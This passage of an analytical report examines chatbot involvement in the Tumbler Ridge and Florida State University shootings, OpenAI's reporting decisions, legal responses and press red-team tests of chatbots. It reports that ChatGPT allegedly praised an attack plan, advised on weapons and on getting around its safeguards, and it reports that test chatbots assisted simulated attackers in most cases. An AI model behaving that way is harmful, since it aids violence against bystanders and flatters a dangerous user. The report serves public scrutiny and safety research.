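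The distinction also affects who was responsible. Managers made the June decision about a specific case. The replies resulted from how OpenAI had trained and tested a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and they could have been harmful even if nobody at the company knew about this user. The plaintiffs connect the two by alleging that OpenAI kept quiet to hide what its product had done, but either charge could be true without the other.

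### What other people knew

Other organizations besides OpenAI had reason to worry about the attacker before the shooting. Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University in British Columbia, writes that RCMP officers had made several mental-health calls to her home and that she had been hospitalized against her will more than once. Police had also seized guns from the household, and their lawful owner, who was not the attacker, had petitioned to get them back.

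She had also allegedly simulated a mass shooting in a shopping mall on Roblox, an online service where users build and play games. She had joined online discussions about gun enthusiasts' videos too. Other users could potentially have seen these activities, unlike her chats. But many people play violent games and talk about guns, so these would have been weak warning signs without the rest of her history.

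In October 2026, American prosecutors charged a 30-year-old woman from Bellingham, Washington, with conspiring to murder people in a foreign country. If they are right, she knew much more about the plan than any company did. They allege that she communicated with the attacker daily for months, gave her money, advised her on deleting messages, agreed to distribute a livestream of the attack and chose not to report the plan. According to the Associated Press, prosecutors also say that she agreed not to call the police even after the attacker told her about the killings at home.

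A grand jury indicted the woman (The Canadian Press, *U.S. grand jury indicts alleged Tumbler Ridge conspirator*, 2026), which means only that there is enough evidence to pursue the case. She pleaded not guilty (WDBO, *Washington resident charged with conspiracy in Canada school shooting pleads not guilty*, 2026). A judge ordered her detained, finding that no conditions of release would keep the community safe. Her lawyer pointed out that federal agents had interviewed her within days of the attack and then left her free for seven months. In December she renewed her request for release, and the two sides were still disputing what her messages reveal, according to News Made Clear (2026).

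KIRO 7's *Bellingham man charged with conspiring to commit murder* (2026) reports that the alleged contact was frequent during the six months before the shooting, or from about August 2025, roughly two months after the ban. A police investigation in June might therefore have found little of this correspondence, but someone still watching the attacker in the winter could have found a great deal.

The police knew about the guns in the home and the psychiatric crises, OpenAI had read her descriptions of shootings, and the woman in Washington allegedly knew about the plan itself. Nobody is known to have combined this information before the attack.

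### What the police could have done with a referral

Whether a referral could have prevented the shooting depends on what the RCMP could lawfully have done in June 2025 and whether they would have done it.

Officers could have started by visiting the attacker. They need no special power to knock on a door and ask questions, but the attacker could have refused to talk, and officers could not have forced their way in without a warrant or an emergency. Even an unproductive visit would have let them compare OpenAI's information with what they already had on file.

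Section 28 of British Columbia's Mental Health Act would have given police a stronger option. It lets an officer take someone to a doctor for examination if the person appears to have a mental disorder and is acting in a way likely to endanger themselves or others. The officer may rely on information from others, so a report from OpenAI could have counted. Police had already apprehended the shooter under the Act more than once. A doctor who finds that the patient meets the criteria can authorize up to 48 hours in hospital, and a second medical certificate can extend the stay to a month, which can then be renewed. A stay that began in June would most likely have ended well before the shooting in February, but it might have led to treatment or closer supervision.

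The police could also have tried to keep her away from guns. Section 117.04 of Canada's Criminal Code allows a court to issue a warrant to seize a person's weapons when having them endangers anyone's safety. After a hearing, a judge can prohibit that person from possessing weapons for up to five years. These powers are harder to use when the guns lawfully belong to someone else in the household, as the ones seized earlier apparently did. They would also have done little against weapons she obtained illegally or made herself.

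A peace bond imposed in the summer of 2025 could still have been in force on the day of the attack. Under section 810.2 of the Criminal Code, someone who reasonably fears that a person will commit a serious violent offence can, with the attorney general's consent, ask a judge to impose conditions for up to 12 months. These can include a ban on weapons, and breaking them is a crime. But the court would have needed reasonable grounds for the fear, and chats without a named target or date might not have been enough by themselves.

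A criminal charge looks much less promising. The offence of uttering threats requires that the speaker meant to intimidate someone or to be taken seriously. Violent scenarios typed to a chatbot, with no identified victim or intended human recipient, would have made a weak case. Without grounds to believe that she had committed or would commit an offence, the police would also have struggled to get a court order for the rest of her chats.

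The RCMP would have had several lawful options, but most depended on someone concluding that the danger was real. Diab doubts that OpenAI could have contributed much to that judgment. Threat assessment relies on a person's intent, capability and history, and OpenAI had only fragments of text. The professionals closest to the attacker already knew a great deal about the risks. Diab suggests that the case may reveal a failure of mental-health care and crisis response more than of AI regulation.

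The same facts can support the opposite conclusion. The police knew her history and knew there had been guns in the home, but they are not known to have seen her descriptions of shootings. OpenAI had those descriptions but lacked the background that would have made them more alarming. A referral would have let the police, the only organization that could compare the two, do so. Diab's point is a stronger argument against making companies predict violence than for OpenAI withholding this information from people better placed to judge it.

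It is unclear whether the RCMP would have acted on a report about disturbing chats. They had already intervened several times without preventing the attack, and they might have filed the report and done nothing more. A visit could have frightened her into stopping, or it could have made her more secretive. She may not have decided on an attack by June 2025, in which case officers might have found a troubled teenager with no plan and understandably closed the case.

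Later evidence would have been more useful to the police. By the winter, according to the plaintiffs and the American prosecutors, she was discussing mass murder on a new account, getting help with equipment, and planning with another person. A referral at that point could have given the police grounds for a search, and perhaps for an arrest, but OpenAI would first have had to notice that the user it had banned had returned.

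## The Florida State University shooting

The attack at Florida State University (FSU) in Tallahassee came ten months before the one at Tumbler Ridge, but the public learned of the chatbot's part in it later. On 17 April 2025, shortly before noon, a gunman opened fire in and around the student union. He killed Robert Morales, 57, who ran the campus dining service, and Tiru Chabba, 45, a catering company executive. Campus police shot the gunman about three minutes after the attack began. Most accounts list six wounded, but some list five, probably because one of the six was hurt while fleeing rather than shot.

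Officers arrested a 20-year-old student at the scene, and prosecutors charged him with two counts of first-degree murder and seven of attempted first-degree murder. He has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors are seeking the death penalty, according to Martin (2026), in *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. The grand jury that indicted him in May 2025 found that he had acted alone. At the schools and colleges he had attended, it found no mental health or behavioural referrals that marked him as a threat.

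### How the chats became public

OpenAI says it found an account it believed belonged to the accused in late April 2025 and told law enforcement. The public didn't hear about it for almost a year. In Las Vegas, the sheriff had announced the soldier's use of ChatGPT within a week, but the soldier was dead and nobody was preparing a trial. WPTV's *Florida AG opens OpenAI investigation after ChatGPT records surface in FSU shooting* reports that State Attorney Jack Campbell, whose office is prosecuting the student in Tallahassee, confirmed that there was evidence concerning ChatGPT but said he would not comment on it outside the courtroom.

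In early April 2026 Ryan Hobbs, a lawyer for Morales's widow, told the Tallahassee Democrat that the accused had been in "constant communication" with ChatGPT before the attack, according to MCAC's *Lawsuit planned against ChatGPT over alleged link to accused FSU gunman*. Court filings showed that more than 200 AI messages were in evidence, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting*. The State Attorney's Office also gave the Florida Phoenix, a news site, more than 13,000 messages dating back to March 2024, which the site described in a story carried by Orlando Weekly.

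The smaller number is presumably what prosecutors consider relevant to the charges. If so, about 2% of the accused's exchanges with ChatGPT were obviously related to the shooting. Much of the rest concerned homework, haircuts, weight loss and girls who had rejected him.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, brought the records to national attention. On 9 April he announced an investigation of OpenAI, accusing it of activities that had "facilitated the recent FSU mass shooting" (Fabbro, 2026, *Florida AG Says Launched An Investigation Into OpenAI, ChatGPT*). Twelve days later he added a criminal investigation. *Incident 1487* (AI Incident Database, 2026) lists 46 news reports on the case, one more than the database had collected on Tumbler Ridge, although its editors did not create the entry until May 2026. The published chats and Uthmeier's accusations were evidently enough to attract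 attention, even though OpenAI's critics had no known flag to cite in the Florida case.

### What the accused asked

On the morning of the attack, the accused asked ChatGPT how the country would react to a shooting at FSU and how many victims it takes to attract media coverage. He also asked how Florida treats school shooters, when the student union was busiest, and how to operate firearms. He sent the last question about three minutes before the shooting began.

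Orlando Weekly reports that ChatGPT answered these questions without asking about the context. In one reply about ammunition, ChatGPT did ask what he planned to use it for, but only to recommend something suitable.

Uthmeier describes the exchanges in stronger terms, saying the chatbot "advised the shooter on what type of gun to use", as well as where and when to find more people, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Florida attorney general alleges ChatGPT advised FSU campus shooter*. The published messages fit a milder description, that ChatGPT explained weapons the accused already had. *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (Mall, 2026), a lawsuit by a woman injured in the attack, alleges that he uploaded photographs of the guns and that ChatGPT identified them. It also alleges conversations about how lethal particular weapons and wounds are, but only "upon information and belief",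 a legal phrase for claims the plaintiff believes but cannot yet prove.

These answers may not have contributed much to the deaths. The last one was about a shotgun, which failed to fire when the gunman tried to use it. He then fetched a handgun from his vehicle. A student could also have known, without asking a chatbot, when the student union fills up. The answers about publicity are harder to dismiss, because someone who wants fame and reads how many deaths will bring it may treat that number as a target.

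Mall argues that the accused could not have carried out the attack without ChatGPT. Little in the published messages supports this. The accused had two guns and knew the campus, and people have carried out many similar shootings without chatbots.

The young man's earlier messages show his distress more clearly than any plan. He had written about suicide since March 2024, and the night before the shooting he told ChatGPT that God had given up on him. He asked about the Oklahoma City bomber at least three times. According to Mall, he also discussed several past school shootings with ChatGPT in the month before the attack. In the messages quoted in the press, he never said that he was going to shoot anyone.

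There is also less sign of encouragement than in the Tumbler Ridge logs. Mall accuses ChatGPT of flattering the accused and reinforcing his sense that it was a friend, but acknowledges that it advised him to seek therapy. It also directed him to a suicide hotline twice, according to Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026). Nobody has produced an exchange in which ChatGPT praised the idea of an attack.

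### Whether OpenAI had flagged the account

No public evidence shows that OpenAI flagged the account before the shooting, or that any employee read the chats. According to the company's statements, it began its search only after hearing about the attack. It did not answer the Florida Phoenix's questions about how its reporting system worked or when it contacted the police. An automated system could still have flagged the account without a reviewer opening the flag, and only OpenAI's internal records could rule that out.

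Mall alleges that ChatGPT failed to escalate the conversations for human review. To show that it should have, the complaint quotes OpenAI's description of its review process. OpenAI published that description in August 2025, four months after the shooting, so it does not establish what the system could do at the time. But the company was probably already scanning for violence in April, because its software flagged the Tumbler Ridge attacker only two months later.

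The difference may lie in how the two people wrote. A classifier can recognise text like the Tumbler Ridge attacker's scenes of gun violence. The accused in Florida mostly asked short factual questions, scattered among ordinary ones. To detect the danger, software would probably have had to connect the question about busy times with the ones about guns, media coverage and a shooting at the same university.

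Reason doubts that even the combination should have caused alarm. It points out that most people who contemplate suicide never become mass shooters and that people naturally look up assassination attempts on a president. This argument is persuasive about the months before the attack but less so about the final morning, when, within about three hours, the accused asked about a shooting at a named place, the crowds there and how to operate a gun.

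Reason also notes that nobody knows whether ChatGPT could draw on the earlier conversations when it answered the later ones. Mall replies, in effect, that OpenAI introduced a memory feature in 2024 and turned it on by default. This matters in judging whether ChatGPT should have refused to answer, but less for monitoring, because OpenAI's software can search stored conversations even if the model cannot draw on them.

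### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI denies responsibility. Its spokesperson Kate Waters told NPR that ChatGPT had given factual answers "that could be found broadly across public sources on the internet" and had not encouraged or promoted illegal activity. The company had made nearly the same argument about the Las Vegas case.

This is mostly fair as a description of the individual answers, since gun manuals and news coverage of past shootings are public. But OpenAI also told the Florida Phoenix that it builds ChatGPT "to understand people's intent and respond in a safe and appropriate way", which raises the question of why ChatGPT did not do so in this case.

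Jill Schiefelbein, an AI strategist who teaches at the University of South Florida, compared OpenAI to a carmaker, saying nobody would blame the carmaker if a driver committed manslaughter (Central Florida Public Media, *Florida pushes into 'uncharted' legal territory with OpenAI probe*, 2026). The comparison works for a product that cannot detect what its user is doing, but less well for a chatbot, which receives the user's questions in writing.

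### The criminal investigation of OpenAI

On 21 April 2026 Uthmeier announced that Florida's Office of Statewide Prosecution had opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI, apparently the first such investigation of the company. In his office's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, he said, "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder". The legal theory is that OpenAI may have been an accomplice. Under Florida law, anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime can be as guilty as the person who commits or attempts it.

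To convict someone as an accomplice, Florida's standard jury instructions require that the person had a conscious intent that the crime be committed, and did or said something intended to bring it about. Uthmeier's comparison with a person is therefore less damaging than it sounds. A gun-shop clerk who explained a safety catch to a future killer would not be guilty of murder unless prosecutors proved that the clerk wanted the killing to happen. Someone who had answered all of the accused's questions in one morning might well have suspected something, but suspicion alone would not meet the intent requirement.

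Uthmeier pointed out that the law has long allowed criminal charges against corporations (Caputo, 2026, *Uthmeier investigating whether ChatGPT is criminally liable for FSU shooting*). Because a corporation has no mind of its own, prosecutors normally rely on what its employees did and intended. No employee is known to have taken part in these conversations. Prosecutors would have to either find someone at OpenAI whose intent extended to this shooting, which seems very unlikely, or persuade a court to accept something less.

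Uthmeier seems to have the second course in mind. He said investigators would look at "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what", and that people should be held accountable if they knew such attacks might happen and put profit first. That describes recklessness or negligence about a general danger, which would fit manslaughter by culpable negligence better than aiding murder, but the announcement cited only the law on accomplices. Even for manslaughter, prosecutors would have to show that OpenAI's conduct caused the deaths, and the doubts about what ChatGPT's answers contributed would make that harder.

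Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Central Florida Public Media that Uthmeier would have a hard time establishing criminal liability. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University, considered the case very important whatever its outcome, because it draws attention to the dangers of these systems. Uthmeier called the territory "uncharted".

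Prosecutors subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and internal training materials on users who threaten to harm others or themselves, and on cooperating with the police, including reporting possible future crimes. They asked for every version in force between 1 March 2024 and 17 April 2026, with the dates of any changes. The period begins in the month of the accused's earliest known messages and ends a year after the attack, so the documents would show whether OpenAI tightened its rules afterwards.

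They also asked for OpenAI's public statements about the attack, and for organisational charts and lists of ChatGPT employees on three dates, the last of which was the day of the shooting. Caputo reports that a second subpoena would cover everything in the accused's account.

Mondaq's *Florida weighs criminal liability for developers* infers that prosecutors are looking for people who knew of a risk, design choices made despite it, and public statements that did not match what the company knew. The announced list includes no request for safety tests or records of how engineers trained ChatGPT to answer questions about weapons. It is therefore better suited to finding out how OpenAI handled threats than how it designed the model, even though the accomplice theory is based on the model's answers. Investigators could use the staff lists to find people who know about the design, and they may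 demand more later.

Uthmeier has since expanded the investigation to include the killing of two University of South Florida students in April 2026, after authorities said that the man accused of stabbing them had also put questions to ChatGPT. The investigation was still under way on 8 September, according to Rohrer (2026) in *Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes in Florida*, and the state had announced no charges against OpenAI or its staff. Espy (2026) reports in *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes* that Uthmeier proposed a law that day creating criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in crimes. The proposal suggests that he is not confident existing offences are enough.

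### The state's civil case

Florida has moved faster in civil court, where it does not have to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. It sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026. The suit went to federal court, but a judge in Fort Pierce sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). The suit is based on consumer-protection law and covers much more than the shooting, including children's safety.

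On 28 September Uthmeier asked a court to halt OpenAI's development of new models. *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (WLRN, 2026) identifies the court as the 10th Judicial Circuit Court in Highlands County. Uthmeier argued that the company cannot properly regulate its own technology, according to *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026). Such an order would be drastic, but it would do little about the danger the FSU case raised, because people could still ask the existing models the same questions.

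### The delayed trial

The murder trial had been due to start on 19 October 2026. At the accused's first in-person hearing, in May, his lawyer asked for more time to prepare (ClickOrlando, *FSU shooting suspect appears in court for first time*, 2026). In August the court moved the trial to 8 June 2027, after the defence cited the volume of evidence and concerns about the accused's mental health. This was at least the third postponement, and *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay* (Chaney, 2026) describes a campus still waiting for a resolution.

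Because of the delay, no jury will consider the chats before the summer of 2027. Campbell has said that AI records often show what suspects were doing and thinking. In a first-degree murder case, the questions the defendant asked about crowds and weapons on the morning of the attack could help prove premeditation. The defence may argue that the same messages show he was a suicidal and disturbed young man.

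Prosecutors in the two cases could also describe ChatGPT's role differently. The State Attorney's Office will probably argue that the accused made his own plan and used ChatGPT as a tool, while the attorney general's office has an interest in presenting ChatGPT as more like a partner. Both can be true under the law, since an accomplice need not have thought of the crime, but each office will have to contend with what the other tells a jury.

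### Why a reporting duty would not have helped

OpenAI's leaders considered a referral in the Tumbler Ridge case and decided against it. As far as anyone knows, they never considered one in the Florida case. A law requiring companies to report dangers they know about would have covered the Canadian case if its threshold had been low enough. It would not have covered the Florida case, because OpenAI did not know that this user posed a danger.

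Lawmakers could extend the duty to dangers that a company should have known about, which in practice would require proactive monitoring. Volokh asked how far people want AI tools to become "a kind of surveillance system" that guesses whether users might be planning crimes.

Monitoring would have had very little time to work. The accused sent his most specific messages in the last three hours, including the question about media coverage at 9:27 a.m., two and a half hours before the first shots. In that time, OpenAI would have had to flag the messages, review them and refer them to the police, who would have had to identify the user and find him. They might have found him in time, because he spent most of the last hour in a campus parking garage. But that would have required an OpenAI team that reviewed such cases within minutes, at any hour, and officers who took a call about a chatbot seriously.

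Tiru Chabba's widow argues in her lawsuit that ChatGPT should have been able to alert someone that police might need to investigate. An automatic alert would save a reviewer's time, but it would also send the police every false alarm.

Once the accused had asked about a shooting at FSU, ChatGPT could have refused to discuss crowds or guns and urged him to get help. This would have been quicker than reporting him, and OpenAI would not have had to tell anyone about him. He might have found the facts elsewhere within minutes, or gone ahead without them, but a refusal might still have interrupted him.

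His messages about suicide began over a year before the attack, which left far more time to respond, but they were much less specific, and OpenAI's August 2025 policy ruled out referrals for self-harm. Anyone who had contacted him about those messages would have been trying to prevent a suicide, probably without knowing that other people were in danger.

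## Press investigations, chatbot tests and opinion polls

The public has learned how attackers used chatbots mostly from journalists and court papers rather than from the companies. The Wall Street Journal revealed OpenAI's decision not to call the police in the Tumbler Ridge case, and a prosecutor's office released the Florida suspect's messages. Politicians responded to each disclosure within days, so the dates give a rough indication of whether they were reacting to the deaths, the help ChatGPT gave, or OpenAI's failure to call the police.

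### The Wall Street Journal report and the Ottawa meeting

For ten days after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, Canadians did not know that OpenAI had banned the attacker. The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms writes in *The danger of government-controlled Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the debate was at first about gun control and then "quickly pivoted" to OpenAI's perceived failure. The Justice Centre is an advocacy group that opposes government control of AI, so it has a reason to present the shift as hasty, but the timing of the official statements supports its account.

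The Wall Street Journal published its report on Friday 20 February 2026. The next day British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the reports "profoundly disturbing" and said police were seeking orders to preserve evidence held by social media and AI companies, according to The Canadian Press (2026). Evan Solomon, the federal AI minister, asked OpenAI's leaders to come to Ottawa. They met him and two other ministers on the evening of Tuesday 24 February.

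Solomon was disappointed by the meeting. He said OpenAI had presented no "substantial new safety measures" but would return with firmer proposals, according to paNOW's *Federal officials express ‘disappointment’ after OpenAI meeting over B.C. shooting* (2026). He expected companies to report credible warning signs quickly when public safety was at risk, instead of reviewing them internally. Eby wanted the federal government to set a threshold above which AI companies must go to the police. He thought this would also protect the companies from privacy complaints. He wanted OpenAI to meet the victims' families and "tell them why they made the call they did". Justice Minister Sean Fraser said the government would regulate AI companies if OpenAI did not make changes, according to Geist (2026).

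All of this was about the decision not to report, because none of the attacker's chats were public yet. Before the meeting, Solomon said he did not know the details of her posts and was not asking the company for them.

OpenAI announced changes two days after the meeting. In April Altman said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police. Eby called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*).

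### The Mother Jones account and the demands of September

In the week of 21 September, Mother Jones published what it said were conversations between the attacker and ChatGPT. The magazine reported that ChatGPT had vividly described how effective a weapon would be in a classroom and advised her on getting around its safeguards. *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026), a version of the story carried by the Canadian news site The Tyee, quotes the chatbot telling her, "You can still be twisted".

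The article did not disclose its sources, as The Canadian Press noted in *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026). Readers had no second account to check the quotations against from September until December, when the plaintiffs quoted the logs in court.

Officials responded before the article was confirmed. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said on 24 September that it had shocked her, and by the next day she had asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat report* (2026). The federal government said the article raised "serious questions" about OpenAI, while Follman was still trying to get answers from the company, Vennavally-Rao reported in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (2026).

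Sharma argued that the right amendments would "change the behaviour of AI companies" by making clear who was accountable. Fraser's office replied that criminal law was already "technology-neutral" and applied to technology companies as to others. On 29 September, Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address the issue in its current session. The Canadian Press pointed out in *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026) that he may have meant only Bill C-34, the digital safety bill his government had introduced earlier in the year. Carney added that his government had been examining the responsibilities and liabilities of AI providers independently of Sharma.

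Diab, the law professor who doubted that OpenAI could have contributed much to a threat assessment, considered Sharma's amendment unnecessary. He thought existing offences and the duties in Bill C-34 would give police and prosecutors adequate tools.

### Deaths, help or silence

In February, when people knew that OpenAI had stayed silent, politicians asked for rules on reporting. Sharma asked for a way to hold the company criminally accountable in September, after people had read what ChatGPT had allegedly told the attacker. Both demands were about the same attack, so the number of deaths cannot explain the change.

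Florida fits the same pattern. Uthmeier had the chats but no evidence that OpenAI had decided against a referral, and he investigated the company as a possible accomplice. But he later demanded its policies on reporting threats, so the two complaints overlap in practice.

The change in Canada may have had another cause. By September, Bill C-34 was already before Parliament and British Columbia was taking OpenAI to court. Sharma may have asked for a criminal law because it was the main measure still missing, regardless of what Mother Jones had published.

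Strong reactions nevertheless seem to come only after deaths. On 2 May 2026, according to Mother Jones, the Wall Street Journal described a Texas teenager who had spent hours with ChatGPT imagining an attack on his school. The chatbot played along, and OpenAI's leaders chose not to contact the authorities. As far as the company knows, the teenager has not hurt anyone. People objected to the same two things in the Tumbler Ridge case, but no government seems to have summoned OpenAI over this one.

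Warnings from before the shooting had even less effect. David Riedman, who studies school shootings, wrote in the autumn of 2025 that he had easily got ChatGPT to produce an attack plan, along with a manifesto he had not asked for. In *ChatGPT helped the Canadian school shooter plot an attack*, Riedman (2026) says that OpenAI's safety team never answered his emails and messages, and that a reporter at The Trace, a news site that covers gun violence, wrote about the problem a month later and also got no response from OpenAI.

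These few cases suggest that a deadly attack makes politicians pay attention, and that they base their demands largely on the latest disclosure. If the Mother Jones account had come out first, Canada might have spent the spring discussing how ChatGPT answers questions about weapons, with the duty to report as a side issue.

### Focusing events

In political science, a focusing event is a sudden shock that pushes a problem up the political agenda. John Kingdon popularized the idea in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Under Thomas Birkland's later, stricter definition, the event must be sudden and fairly rare, it must do harm or reveal possible greater harm, the harm must fall on a particular place or group, and the public and policymakers must learn of the event at almost the same time.

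The shooting easily meets this definition. OpenAI's part in it fits less well, because some people at the company had known about the attacker since June 2025, and the police learned of the banned account before the public did. The Wall Street Journal report was almost a second focusing event, but its impact came from the shooting.

Kingdon also argued that such events usually help people who already have a proposal and are waiting for a problem to attach it to, and rarely produce a policy from nothing. Canada already had several proposals. Laidlaw told The Canadian Press that during work on online safety legislation in 2021, some people suggested requiring companies to report to the police, but the government dropped the idea after strong opposition. A 2024 bill on online harms died before the 2025 election. The government was drafting a replacement when the OpenAI story broke, and had not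 decided whether the new bill would cover chatbots, according to The Logic, a Canadian business news site.

After the shooting, the government reconvened an expert panel on online safety, which was expected to advise on that question. The bill the government introduced later that year covered chatbots. The shooting therefore probably helped determine what went into the bill, though it was not the bill's origin.

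The best evidence that mass shootings can prompt legislatures to act comes from *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (2020), in which Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin studied about 25 years of American state legislation. In the year after a mass shooting, legislators in the affected state introduced 15% more firearm bills. The increase was larger when the shooting received more media coverage, and it was far out of proportion to the small share of gun deaths that mass shootings cause.

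After a shooting, states with Republican-controlled legislatures enacted more laws that loosened gun restrictions. The number of laws that tightened restrictions did not increase significantly, even where Democrats controlled the legislature.

It is unclear how far this applies to AI, where party positions are less settled than on guns. The study suggests that a wave of proposals after an attack is easier to predict than a wave of new laws. It does not show that the laws will address whatever went wrong.

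### The test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN

Newspapers and campaigners have also tested chatbots by posing as people planning violence. The best-known test is *Killer Apps*, by CNN's investigations unit and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which campaigns against online abuse. They ran it between 5 November and 11 December 2025, according to MEXC, and published the results after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. CCDH's summary, reposted in beSpacific's *Killer Apps*, cites the shooting as proof that the danger is real.

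The researchers posed as 13-year-old boys and tested ten chatbots: ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Microsoft Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Character.AI, Replika and Snapchat's My AI. They wrote nine scenarios set in the United States and nine in Ireland, including school shootings, knife attacks, assassinations and bombings. Each scenario had four prompts. The first two hinted that the user was thinking about violence, and the last two asked for help with a location and a weapon. Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* reports that the researchers tried each combination twice and collected 720 answers, or 72 per chatbot.

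An answer counted as assistance if it contained actionable information. The chatbots assisted about three-quarters of the time and discouraged violence in 12% of cases, according to the Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’: Chatbots helped researchers plot deadly attacks*. ChatGPT assisted in 61% of cases. Perplexity and Meta AI assisted most often, in 100% and 97% of cases, according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*. Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, encouraged violence in seven cases.

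Claude refused in 49 of its 72 answers and discouraged the user in 76% of them, so in at least six answers it discouraged the user without refusing. These figures also mean that Claude gave almost two-thirds of all the discouraging answers the researchers recorded.

My AI was the only other chatbot to refuse more than half the time, even though Gizmodo describes it as a wrapper around ChatGPT, which usually helped. If that description is right, a company can make the same underlying technology much more cautious by adding instructions and filters. However, My AI's refusals were short, and it seldom tried to dissuade the user.

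Gizmodo thought the test limited in scope and statistical rigour. Each chatbot's 72 answers came from only 18 scenarios and so were not independent, which makes small differences between the scores nearly meaningless. Some of the requests also resembled ordinary searches. In one scenario, the user asked how to find a map of a school and where to buy a gun nearby. Neither question alone would alarm most people, and the reason to refuse comes from the two earlier hints.

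The testing also included no comparison group of innocent users. A chatbot could get a perfect score by refusing every question about guns, knives and school buildings, including legitimate ones from hunters, cooks and parents. To show that a model can recognise danger, researchers would also have to measure how often it refuses people who mean no harm.

OpenAI called the methods "flawed and misleading" and said it had since updated its model. Google said the researchers had used an older version of Gemini. Meta said it had fixed the problem and that it had contacted police around the world more than 800 times in 2025 about possible school attacks, though CCDH and CNN did not test such referrals.

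### The Mother Jones test

Follman ran a much smaller test for Mother Jones on 14 April 2026, five months before he published the Tumbler Ridge chats. He opened a free ChatGPT account and pretended to be preparing for a mass shooting, asking questions based on his 14 years of reporting on such attacks. He mentioned past school massacres and police shooting back, though he never said outright that he meant to kill anyone.

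ChatGPT became cautious early in his first attempt. In his second, which lasted about 20 minutes, it praised his ideas and gave him advice on weapons, training and recording the attack. Its safeguards returned from time to time, and it refused more consistently towards the end.

Follman showed the full exchange to a threat assessment expert, who spoke on condition of anonymity. The expert called the results "very disturbing" and considered the safeguards sporadic at best.

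Follman's 20-minute conversation with one chatbot shows that such a failure can happen, but not how often. He did not score the answers or repeat the conversation under controlled conditions, and he knows far more about mass shootings than most people who might plan one. Mother Jones also disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. The conversation took place two months after Tumbler Ridge, while OpenAI was telling governments that it had strengthened its safeguards.

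OpenAI declined to tell Follman whether its automated review had flagged his account or what had happened next. If software flagged the account and a reviewer recognised a journalist's experiment, the monitoring worked even though the model failed. But someone planning an attack could have had the same conversation unnoticed if nothing flagged it. CCDH's published results also don't include whether its test accounts were flagged. Both tests therefore offer evidence about how chatbots answer dangerous questions, but almost none about whether companies notice the people who ask them.

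### What a chatbot adds to a search engine

OpenAI responded to criticism over the Las Vegas and Florida cases by saying that its chatbot had given out public information. The tests by CCDH and Mother Jones cannot show whether this is a good defence, because neither organisation compared the chatbots' answers with search engine results.

Tech Against Terrorism, a London-based non-profit, did compare chatbot answers with web search. It put almost 2,500 single questions drawn from real terrorist uses to 27 models and published the results in *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (July 2026). Around a third of the answers gave usable help "beyond what is easily found by web search". The models fully refused 57% of the time, so roughly three-quarters of the remaining answers gave such help.

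That proportion is high, but anyone can download most of the models tested, so the average is a poor guide to how ChatGPT would respond. The questions also covered terrorism in general, including explosives and improvised chemical weapons, where expert knowledge matters more than in a shooting. The organisation also has an interest in the result, because it offers to help AI developers build safeguards.

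Klempner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, argues that a lack of skill has held back mass-casualty attacks more than a lack of motivation has, and that AI supplies some of the knowledge needed to plan them. This is convincing for bombs, but less so for the attacks in Florida and Pirkkala, where the attackers used guns and a knife and already knew the place.

Chatbots may have more effect on how much effort planning takes. A search engine returns pages that the user has to read, compare and combine, while a chatbot can do this in one reply and then revise the result if the user objects. The time saved may matter, because slower planning gives someone more time to lose interest or be noticed.

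A chatbot also responds to the user's mood. Follman's expert said that young mass shooters in particular are often deeply ambivalent about killing others and themselves. Threat assessment professionals try to reach the part of the person that does not want to kill, by asking what is wrong and urging them to tell someone. The expert found essentially nothing in ChatGPT's replies that addressed this ambivalence. ChatGPT called the plan a great idea. A list of search results would not have done that, although it would not have addressed the ambivalence either.

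Threat assessment specialists told Mother Jones that chatbots make moving from violent thoughts towards action far easier than ordinary internet use does. They based this on cases in which someone intervened before any violence occurred. These cases are confidential, so outsiders cannot check how large a part the chatbot played. The specialists also see only people who have already caused alarm.

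The same features can also protect people. In one of CCDH's Irish scenarios, Claude refused to answer a question about buying knives because the user had earlier asked about revenge, school stabbings and a particular school. Its reply mentioned "serious concerns about your intentions" and gave contact details for crisis services. A chatbot that can connect questions in this way can offer more protection than a search engine, if its developer has trained it to do so.

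Tech Against Terrorism has counted more than 30 public cases in which AI assisted terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence, linked to more than 70 deaths. The cases show that attackers use the technology, but not how many of those people would have died anyway, which is the main question in comparing chatbots with search engines.

### Polls on reporting users

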